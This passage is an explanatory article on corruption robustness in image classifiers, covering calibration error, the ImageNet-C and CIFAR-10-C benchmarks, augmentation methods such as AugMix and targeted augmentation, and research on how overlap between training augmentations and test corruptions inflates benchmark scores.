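# Known invariances and benchmark leakage in robustness research

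## Shifts, augmentation, calibration and the corruption benchmarks

Robustness research studies how well a trained machine learning model keeps working when its inputs change. Much of it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "frog" or "bus" to a picture. Researchers train a classifier on pictures altered in some ways, then test it on pictures altered in other ways. Those who design the training often know roughly what the test contains, and researchers disagree about how much that knowledge should count against a good score.

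In a small experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained a classifier on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. The training included no motion blur, yet the classifier clearly beat one trained on clean pictures when the test pictures had motion blur. A picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks rather like a blurred picture, so the score would be the same whether the classifier had learned to recognise objects under disturbances in general or the training had already contained the test corruption in another form.

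### Shifts, augmentation and invariance

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose a company trains a plant-identification app on sharp daylight photographs, and a customer uses it to photograph the same kinds of plants at dusk through a scratched lens. Mintun and colleagues list lighting, camera quality, photo filters and compression as typical causes.

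In shifts like these, the appearance of the input changes but the relationship between input and answer stays the same. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual notation, in which X is the image, Y is the label, and P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that lowers its quality but leaves the correct label the same. Some shifts do change P(Y|X). If botanists reclassify a shrub, for example, the correct label for an unchanged photograph changes, and training on foggy images will not help.

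The most common remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training set with their labels unchanged. For example, flipping a photograph of a cat from left to right and keeping the label "cat" adds a training example without collecting new data. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) write in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that augmentation can add information to the learning process or enforce the model's invariance to corruptions.

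"Invariance" can mean that a change to the input, such as mirroring a photo of a cat, leaves the correct answer the same, or that it leaves a model's output the same. Designers use augmentation to try to give a model the invariances they believe the task has. They can be wrong about the task. A mirrored "b" is a "d", so a model that reads letters will get worse if its designers mirror the alphabet and keep the labels. Choosing an augmentation therefore means making a claim about the world, and whether that claim is true doesn't depend on what any benchmark contains. This is why many researchers regard augmentation as a legitimate prior, meaning knowledge that the designers put in before the model sees any data.

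Designers cannot make such claims about changes that never occur to them. A shift is anticipated if the designers had it in mind, or their training data covered it, before anyone tested or used the model. Any other shift is unanticipated. A shift can therefore count as anticipated by accident. For example, a collection of pictures scraped from the web may include many foggy scenes even though nobody on the team thought about fog.

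### Calibration

People who rely on a classifier also want to know when it is likely to be wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that uses a network to detect obstructions. If the network is unsure whether something is in the road, the car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. In medicine, a low-confidence diagnosis should go to a doctor. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, consider well-calibrated uncertainty especially important under distribution shift, where it indicates when to trust an output.

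A classifier typically attaches to each label a number between 0 and 1, its confidence. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of the predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% are right. With Ŷ for the predicted label and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Nobody can check this at every value of p with a finite number of test pictures, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

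$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions and B_m is the set of predictions that fall into bin m. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If there are no other predictions, the ECE is also 0.20. A perfect ECE is 0.

If we now add 300 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right, their gap is zero and the ECE of the whole set falls to 0.05, even though the confident predictions are as unreliable as before. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which stays at 0.20 in this example.

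Binning can hide calibration error. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions at 82% confidence, 92 of them right, and another 100 at 88% confidence, 78 of them right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin shows no gap, although each group is off by ten points. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can only reduce the apparent error. The number of bins also matters. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions and found relative differences of up to about 13% in ECE between 10 bins and 20. That was a hard case because the model's reported confidences clustered on a few values, but small differences in ECE between two papers that binned differently probably mean little.

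A classifier can have a low ECE and poor accuracy. One that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. Similarly, a classifier can lose a great deal of accuracy in fog and remain calibrated if its confidence drops by as much. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same. Guo and colleagues found modern networks overconfident even without a shift. They recommend temperature scaling, which uses a separate set of labelled examples to adjust all confidences with a single parameter. They assumed that these examples come from the same distribution as the test data, which is no longer true under a shift.

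### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

To measure robustness to corruptions one first has to say which corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr]$$

Corruption robustness is the average rate at which a classifier f still gives the correct label y after a corruption c is applied to a random picture x. Each corruption is drawn in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. Research on adversarial examples instead looks for the worst small change that an attacker could make.

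Nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in the world, so Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a substitute. They used algorithms to apply 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting 75 conditions contain 50,000 pictures each, for a total of 3,750,000, the figure given in *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which still uses the benchmark.

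| Family | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruption types have a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms on lenses and windows. The mildest severity is barely visible, and the worst ruins the image. Where possible, the corruption varies between images; the fog pattern, for example, is different in each one. The extra corruptions are for validation, when researchers compare versions of a model before the final test.

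Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier by comparison with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption type c they add up the error rates E of the classifier f at severities 1 to 5 and divide by AlexNet's total:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{E_c(f,1) + E_c(f,2) + \cdots + E_c(f,5)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet},1) + E_c(\text{AlexNet},2) + \cdots + E_c(\text{AlexNet},5)}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of pictures with Gaussian noise, averaged over severities, and 56.5% of those with altered brightness. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has corruption errors of 80% and 57% on these two types, so it mislabels about 71% and 32% of the pictures. Its mCE is 76.7%, which means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of pictures wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives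 more weight to improvements on the corruptions AlexNet handles better. Cutting the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers that corruption error by 1.8 points, while the same cut on Gaussian noise lowers its corruption error by only 1.1.

A classifier can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore counts only the errors that corruption adds. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71%, an increase of 47 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45. Across all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

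CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types, at five severities, to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square and fall into ten classes. Researchers commonly report a plain average of error or accuracy, without dividing by AlexNet's error. Siedel and colleagues, for example, report 93.54% accuracy. Experiments on small pictures take little compute, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, that results on pictures of this size do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

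### The training rule and its gap

The fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are of interest mainly for what they indicate about other corruptions. Drawing conclusions about untested conditions from results on tested ones requires a linking assumption. Hendrycks and Dietterich openly assume that better performance on ImageNet-C should indicate general gains in robustness, because the corruptions are diverse and numerous.

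That assumption would fail if researchers trained on the test corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in the 2018 version that a network "should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions" used to generate ImageNet-C. They wanted the benchmark to test novel corruptions, which they noted people handle easily, as when a new Instagram filter comes out. In the 2019 version, they still told researchers not to train on the corruptions, but in the formal protocol they only discouraged the practice and asked anyone who did it to disclose it. They added in an appendix that fitting the corruption types would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness.

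That last worry is about benchmark leakage, which is the use of information about the test, in training or in choosing a model, that makes the score overstate performance on what the test is meant to represent. Researchers have mostly taken the rule seriously. For the augmentation method *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) removed every operation they judged to overlap with ImageNet-C. Six years later, Siedel and colleagues still excluded the test's noise types from the random noise they used in training.

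But the rule excludes only transformations identical to those in the test, not similar ones. It allows uniform noise but not Gaussian noise, although the two differ only in the distribution from which each pixel's random disturbance is drawn, and both look like grain. The official validation set has the same weakness. Its speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the test, and the 2018 version expressly permitted training on them. Mintun and colleagues argue that this set is too similar to the test to serve its purpose, and that similar transformations require the same care as identical ones.

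Overlap, in the broad sense, is similarity between what a model saw in training and the shifts on which it is tested, whether or not the two are identical. It is hard to forbid because it comes in degrees. The stated reason for the rule against training on the test corruptions is novelty, which would seem to exclude near-copies as well. But almost any useful augmentation resembles some corruption, so a ban on all resemblance would leave little to train with. Hendrycks and Dietterich faced this problem with cropping, a standard augmentation, which they allow while conceding that it overlaps with the sideways shifts in ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark for small disturbances.

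The rule is even harder to apply to large training sets, because it requires knowing what is in the training data. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large collection of images from the web, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar distortions. They say it is unclear whether models trained on such collections generalise better or have merely been exposed to the test distortions. ImageNet-C is still used to evaluate large models. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general-purpose vision model, claims the best result on it among the models compared.

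A stricter test uses a held-out shift, a type of shift that researchers use in neither training nor model selection. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) partly does this by reporting results on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), a set of ten further corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose for being unlike the originals.

Researchers draw three lessons from this. Some argue that designers who expect noise, blur and fog should train for them, because the goal is a model that handles the shifts it will actually meet. Others argue that overlap between training and test corruptions inflates the results, so a gain on the benchmark overstates the gain in robustness to corruptions in general. A third group accepts that the gain on expected shifts may be real but argues that it gives no assurance about unexpected ones.

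## The case for building expected shifts into training

Training pictures alone never determine how a classifier should treat other pictures. Suppose every elephant photograph in a training set comes from one camera with three trees in view. A rule that responds to elephants and a rule that responds to the three trees will fit those photographs equally well. More photographs from the same camera won't separate the two rules, because the trees will be in those too. Training a classifier to work at another location therefore requires an assumption that the photographs don't supply.

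If some assumption is unavoidable, the best one to build into training is a true statement that a certain change doesn't affect the label. Without it, the network's architecture and training procedure still determine how it generalises, and nobody designed them for the particular task. When the task is recognising elephants, a zoologist can at least check the claim that background trees don't affect whether an animal is an elephant.

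In symbols, with x for the picture, y for the label and T for a set of transformations that the designers choose, the claim is

$$p(y \mid t(x)) = p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

For photographs of cats, T might contain mirroring, small rotations and a slight darkening. The task is invariant to these transformations because they don't change the correct label, and a model f is invariant to them if f(t(x)) = f(x). Augmentation achieves this only approximately. During training, the network sees a random sample of transformed pictures, and training reduces its average error over them. The network can do well on average and still get some transformations wrong, and nothing guarantees invariance on new pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that networks trained on shifted pictures remain highly sensitive to a shift of a single pixel.

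*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a stricter approach by making invariance a hard constraint on training. It describes the variation between sources of data as a function G(x, e), which turns an underlying picture x into its appearance in environment e. Designers still have to know or estimate G, so this approach needs the same kind of knowledge as less strict ones.

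People who deploy a model often have some knowledge of the corruptions it will meet. The operators of a factory camera, for example, know that dirt will collect on the lens. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) remark in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that popular corruption benchmarks assume a model has no such prior knowledge.

### Targeted augmentation

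Designing a good augmentation takes more than knowing that the background will change, because some of the background may be useful. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) work out which parts of an input to vary and which to leave alone. They study data from many domains, where a domain is a single source such as one camera, hospital or microphone. They divide an input's features into four kinds, according to whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across all domains.

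| Kind of feature | Varies between domains | Predicts the label | Example in a wildlife photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Spurious domain-dependent | Yes | No | Whether the background has two trees or three |

Generic augmentations, such as mirroring, randomise only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that varies between domains, including the habitat. Targeted augmentations randomise the spurious features but keep the habitat, which helps identify wild animals because they live only in certain places. The habitat may be needed when the animal is blurred, distant or half hidden.

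Gao and colleagues analyse the three strategies in a linear model. Each domain has hidden attributes, some robust and some spurious, and the model sees noisy versions of them. The label depends on the object features and the robust attributes. There are D training domains and p_dom domain-dependent features, of which p_rob are robust. If D is small, the spurious attributes will happen to line up with the robust ones in the training data, as the three trees did with the savanna, and the model will use both. For D below p_dom, a model trained without augmentation has an expected excess error on new domains of at least

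$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right), \qquad C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{rob}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

Excess error is squared error beyond that of the best possible linear model. Here τ² is the variance of the attributes between domains, γ² is the ratio of τ² to the variance within a domain, and β_rob contains the weights of the robust attributes in the label. The bound holds even with unlimited examples from each training domain, so collecting more pictures from the same cameras doesn't remove the problem.

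Generic augmentation leaves this bound unchanged. Domain-invariant augmentation gives an excess error of exactly C for any number of domains, because the model can no longer use the habitat. With targeted augmentation, the excess error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once D is large enough compared with p_rob. Gao and colleagues' simulations used 5 robust features, 500 spurious features and γ² = 10. For those values and 200 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.60C without augmentation and at most about 0.07C with targeted augmentation.

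The simulations agree with the theory when data is plentiful. With only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation also helped, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. The analysis assumes that the designers have sorted the features correctly and that the test domains come from the same population as the training domains. It therefore supports targeted augmentation for new cameras from that population, but doesn't cover other kinds of camera.

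Gao and colleagues then tried the idea on three real tasks, testing on domains absent from training. In iWildCam, a model identifies the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera. The targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty background from a camera that has photographed the same species. In Camelyon17, a model predicts whether a piece of a tissue slide contains a tumour, and the augmentation varies the stain colour. In BirdCalls, a model identifies a bird from a recording, and the augmentation pastes the call onto background sound from the same region and varies the microphone settings.

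| Task | Measure | Best competing method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls | Macro F1 | 31.8% | 37.8% |

The F1 score for a species combines how often a model is right when it identifies that species with how often it finds the species when it is present. Macro F1 averages these scores across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

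Gao and colleagues also tested whether keeping the habitat mattered. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera gave an iWildCam score of 34.7%, compared with 36.5% for matched backgrounds and 30.2% without augmentation. On BirdCalls, mixing sounds from all regions gave 33.7%, compared with 37.8% for matched regions. On the familiar microphones, the unmatched and matched versions scored about the same (76.0% and 75.6%), so a test on those microphones would not have shown the difference.

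Keeping the habitat involves a prediction about future shifts. Gao and colleagues argue that wild African elephants are very unlikely to turn up in Guatemala, and that guarding against such extreme shifts lowers accuracy on the common ones. This is reasonable for a wildlife survey, but it would be a poor choice for zoo photographs.

Targeted augmentation helps less when a model has already been trained on a lot of other data. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on pictures and text. Varying the stain colour raised its Camelyon17 accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, and pasting animals raised its iWildCam score from 43.5% to 45.5%. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP beat the smaller networks that had it.

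*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) compared pretraining on unlabelled data with augmentations designed for the expected shift. On Camelyon17, pretraining on unlabelled slides with generic augmentations raised accuracy at the new hospitals from 65.2% to 91.4%, slightly above the 90.5% from stain augmentation alone. On iWildCam, pretraining on unlabelled pictures barely helped (30.4% to 31.2%), while pasting animals onto other backgrounds gave 36.1%. Using both methods gave the best results, 94.9% on Camelyon17 and 36.9% on iWildCam. More data can therefore sometimes replace the designers' knowledge of the shift, but it did not do so on iWildCam.

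Qu and Xie also took an augmentation from physics. Astronomers have expert labels only for bright, nearby objects such as supernovae, because labelling faint ones would require expensive follow-up observations. Physics predicts how a nearby object would look from further away. Qu and Xie fitted a smooth model to each object's measured brightness, rescaled its times and wavelengths, and adjusted the brightness for the greater distance. They chose the new distances to roughly match those in the target data.

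Physics-based augmentation by itself raised accuracy on the wider set of objects, many of them faint and distant, from 61.3% to 67.5%. Adding pretraining raised it to 79.9%, above the 77.4% of an earlier, heavily tuned model with expert-designed features. On nearby objects, the augmentation by itself lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.8%. Qu and Xie think this drop is probably due to the strength of the augmentation.

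### Augmentation without an expert

Knowledge like this is hard to acquire and reuse. *D-GAP* (2025) notes that pasting animals requires a way to separate them from the background, and that stain augmentation requires expertise in staining chemistry. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for an augmentation that works across datasets without an expert.

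Their method uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, its strength, and a phase, its position. The phases carry much of the structure of a picture, while the amplitudes mainly carry its general appearance. Given a training picture x₁ and a picture x₂ from another domain, Wang and colleagues mix the amplitudes A within a randomly chosen part of the spectrum,

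$$A(\hat{x}) = (1-\lambda)\,A(x_1) + \lambda\,A(x_2),$$

and keep the phases and the label of x₁. The number λ controls how much of the other picture's appearance enters. They then blend the result with a direct pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two pictures, to restore detail that the frequency mixing can damage.

This gave 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 38.3% on BirdCalls, better than the augmentations that Gao and colleagues designed by hand. On iWildCam it gave 36.3%, just below their 36.5%. The comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues started from pretrained networks. Their Camelyon17 network already reached 91.4% without the mixing, so the mixing accounts for about five points. Pixel mixing alone lowered the score to 69.8%, while frequency mixing alone raised it to 95.3%.

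Wang and colleagues report a larger gain on Galaxy10, where a model trained on galaxy pictures from one telescope classifies pictures from another. Their method reached 62.3%, against 53.2% for the best generic augmentation. All the labelled training pictures came from one telescope, so the team took the second picture in each mixture from the unlabelled test set. The method therefore built the expected shift into training by using pictures from the test telescope.

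The method that Wang and colleagues call dataset-agnostic still relies on an invariance, namely that a picture can take on some of another's amplitudes without changing its label. This assumption is much broader than one about a particular dye, and it would be risky when telling apart two bird species that differ mainly in colour.

### AugMix

AugMix is a broad augmentation of this kind for ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to improve robustness to corruptions that the training does not contain. It starts from a list of simple operations, such as rotating a picture, moving it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, and proceeds as follows:

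1. Build three chains, each consisting of one to three randomly chosen operations. Where an operation can be weak or strong, such as a rotation of 2 or 15 degrees, draw its strength at random.
2. Apply each chain to the original picture, which gives three altered versions.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and average the altered versions with those weights.
4. Draw another random number m between 0 and 1, and combine m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of that average.

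If the three altered versions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original's share m is 0.4, the final picture is 40% original and 30%, 18% and 12% of the altered versions. Applying many operations in a row can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains of operations with the original gives variety with less damage.

Each training picture goes through the procedure twice. The network then produces three sets of label probabilities, p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the two mixtures. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

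$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\Vert\, M),$$

where L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, λ sets the weight of the second term, and M is the average of the three sets of probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each set is from that average. The second term is zero when all three sets are the same, so the network pays a price whenever its output changes between versions of a picture. This targets f(t(x)) = f(x) more directly than ordinary augmentation, though still only on average over the training pictures.

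Hendrycks and colleagues left operations that overlap with ImageNet-C out of AugMix. They excluded noise, blur, changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture. They also removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment, a competing method that searches for good combinations of augmentations, before comparing it with AugMix.

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the average error over four network designs to 12.5%, from 29.0% with standard training. The restricted AutoAugment reduced it to 26.0%. Error on clean pictures hardly changed (5.4% against 5.1%), so a general gain in accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error fell from 80.6% to 68.4%.

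Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of one of the four designs separately. Random chains alone cut the CIFAR-10-C error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term brought it to 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Adding Mixup, which blends two different training pictures, raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing wasn't always better.

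Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This metric squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. In the earlier example with an ECE of 0.05, where a quarter of the predictions had a gap of 0.20, the RMS error is 0.10.

| Training method | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10 | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C |
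|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Restricted AutoAugment | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Averaged over the four designs, Mixup improved calibration on corrupted pictures but made it much worse on clean ones, whereas AugMix improved it on both. AugMix also made the network more accurate on these corruptions, without using any of the fifteen test transformations. These gains may not extend to less similar corruptions, but they are good evidence that designers can benefit from a general idea of what to expect without copying the test.

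### False and excessive invariance

One objection is that an assumed invariance can be false, as with the mirrored "b". Designers have to get the size of a change right as well as its type. A cat can be rotated by any amount, and a 6 by ten degrees, without changing the correct label, but half a turn makes the 6 a 9. Hendrycks and colleagues note that swapping a bird's colours can turn it into another species, and they say AugMix leaves a picture's content only "approximately preserved".

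Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when researchers build in too broad an invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In much work on adversarial examples, researchers try to make a classifier keep its label whenever no pixel changes by more than a bound ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the notation above, T then contains all such changes, and these researchers assume that none of them alters the correct answer.

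That assumption fails for handwritten digits at commonly used bounds. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits automatically, keeping every change within 0.4, and showed them to people. For 37 of the digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand under the same bound, 88% of the edited digits met that threshold.

One classifier's designers had proved that it keeps the correct label under any change up to 0.4 on at least 87% of test digits. On 100 automatically altered digits, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the label people gave only 63% of the time. On hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it concerns the digits' original labels. An ordinary robustness test also uses those labels, so it would count these errors as successes.

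A classifier with such robustness can do worse than one with no defence. On the automatically altered digits that people relabelled, a network with no defence matched the human labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a classifier with 60% accuracy against conventional attacks at the same bound, matched them 8% of the time.

A smaller bound only partly solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained with a bound of 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to relabelled digits with changes of 0.3 or more. Training for a modest invariance had made the network insensitive to larger changes that matter. They also proved that building a distance measure that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Researchers therefore can't expect a simple formula to pick out all the harmless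 changes.

Designers who build in known invariances don't need such a formula, only a few changes that they know to be harmless. Tramèr and colleagues suggest augmenting the training data with such changes as a partial remedy. When they added small rotations and shifts, their robust networks agreed with people more often, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one. All these experiments used MNIST, a dataset of simple handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large pixel changes. The results are strong evidence against treating every small change as harmless, but weaker evidence against checked claims that a specific change is harmless.

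Laboratories stain tissue slides with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and differences in technique give each hospital's slides a characteristic colour. Gao and colleagues' augmentation converts each pixel's colour into amounts of dye, randomly rescales and shifts those amounts, and converts them back into a colour. It doesn't change the shapes of the cells, which pathologists need in order to recognise a tumour. Whether or not it counts as fair preparation for this particular test, the augmentation is based on specific knowledge of how laboratories make slides.

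Designers could not have learned from the training slides that staining does not affect whether tissue contains a tumour. Gao and colleagues found that, in slides from the three training hospitals, colour differed enough between patches with and without tumours for a model to use a colour threshold as a clue. Someone who estimated p(y | x) from those slides alone would have concluded that changing the stain changes the probability of a tumour.

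## The case that overlap with the benchmark inflates the result

Hendrycks and colleagues kept noise, blur and the other test corruptions out of AugMix, and networks trained with it still did much better on those corruptions. Mintun and colleagues argue that leaving out the exact corruptions may not be enough. Several ordinary operations mixed together can produce an image that resembles a test corruption, even if none of them does so alone.

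Mintun and colleagues tested classifiers on motion-blurred CIFAR-10 pictures. Training with geometric operations, such as overlaid shifts, helped. Classifiers trained on overlaid copies with altered colours did no better than one trained on clean pictures. If augmentation taught a network to withstand disturbances in general, the colour operations should have helped too. Overlaid recoloured copies don't look blurred, so resemblance to the test is the more likely explanation for the benefit from geometric operations.

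### Minimal sample distance

To go beyond a single example, Mintun and colleagues measured how much an augmentation resembles a corruption. They used the numbers in the last hidden layer of a classifier, which summarise a picture just before the network chooses a label. Comparing pixels wouldn't work, because two grainy copies of a photograph look alike to a person but differ in almost every pixel. The researchers trained the classifier with only the default augmentation, so that its features wouldn't depend on the augmentations under study.

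For a transformation t, they define

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr],$$

where f̂(x) is the list of features for a picture x and D_S is a random sample of training pictures. The subtraction removes most of what the picture shows and leaves the effect of the transformation. Two transformations are similar if the distance between their values of f is small.

An augmentation scheme produces many random transformations, and so does a corruption such as impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over the picture. The obvious comparison is between their averages:

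$$d_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \lVert \mu_a - \mu_c \rVert.$$

Here μ_a is the average of f over the scheme's augmentations, μ_c is its average over the random versions of the corruption, and MMD stands for maximal mean discrepancy. Mintun and colleagues tried this measure while controlling the similarity. They trained networks on impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the MMD rose linearly, but the test error stayed low until the share was almost zero. They explain that networks can memorise rare examples, so a few noisy pictures are enough to keep the error low.

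A useful measure should therefore depend on the nearest augmentation, however rarely it occurs. Their minimal sample distance (MSD) is

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \mu_c \rVert,$$

where A is a finite sample of transformations from the augmentation scheme. Suppose, to simplify, that f is a single number and the corruption has the value 10. If 99 augmentations out of 100 have the value 0 and one has the value 9, the MMD is 9.91 but the MSD is only 1. The MSD correctly indicates that the network has seen something close to the corruption.

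### The 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues then took nine basic operations used in AugMix, five geometric and four affecting colour, and made an augmentation scheme from each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible subsets. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's MSD to that corruption, computed from 100,000 sampled augmentations per scheme.

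Mintun and colleagues report Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if schemes nearer to a corruption always have lower error, and near 0 if distance and error are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). They suspect that brightness varies so much between ordinary pictures that their features represent it badly. The pattern was much the same when they took the features from a different type of network.

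The distance failed in a more limited way on fog. The correlation over the 512 schemes was 0.68, but the distance did not predict how well AutoAugment, which searches for good combinations of augmentations, would do on fog.

Part of the correlation could arise because a scheme with more operations will usually contain something near any given corruption, and the extra variety might also make a network better in general. But variety alone wouldn't explain the specific effects of individual operations. Adding one that inserts bright pixels brought schemes much closer to impulse noise and hardly changed their distance to motion blur, while adding sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur.

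Mintun and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of similarity in an experiment in their supplement. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on subsets. About 1,000 randomly chosen transformations were enough to match ordinary AugMix, which would use around 5 million in a training run. About 100 of the nearest transformations were enough to beat it, though only by around one percentage point. Networks trained on the farthest transformations were around five points worse.

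Choosing the 100 nearest transformations is a clear case of benchmark leakage, because it uses the test to select the training data. The gain is small because ordinary AugMix already produces near matches sometimes. The result for the farthest transformations can also be read more favourably. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of 13.1% for AugMix without its consistency term, the version closest to the one in this experiment. Adding five points gives about 18%, still far below the roughly 27% of a network without such augmentation. Even the transformations least similar to the test corruptions seem to help a good deal, although some may still resemble them a little.

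### Patch Gaussian

The resemblance is much more obvious in Patch Gaussian. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) built this method from two earlier ones. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture, improved accuracy on clean pictures but not robustness to noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole picture improved robustness to noise but lowered clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square. With a very large square it becomes ordinary Gaussian noise, and with very strong noise it destroys the contents of the square, much as Cutout does.

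On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Patch Gaussian reached 96.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 96.2% for standard training and 94.1% for training with noise over the whole image. Its error on the corruption benchmark, measured by mCE, was also about 20% lower than the standard network's.

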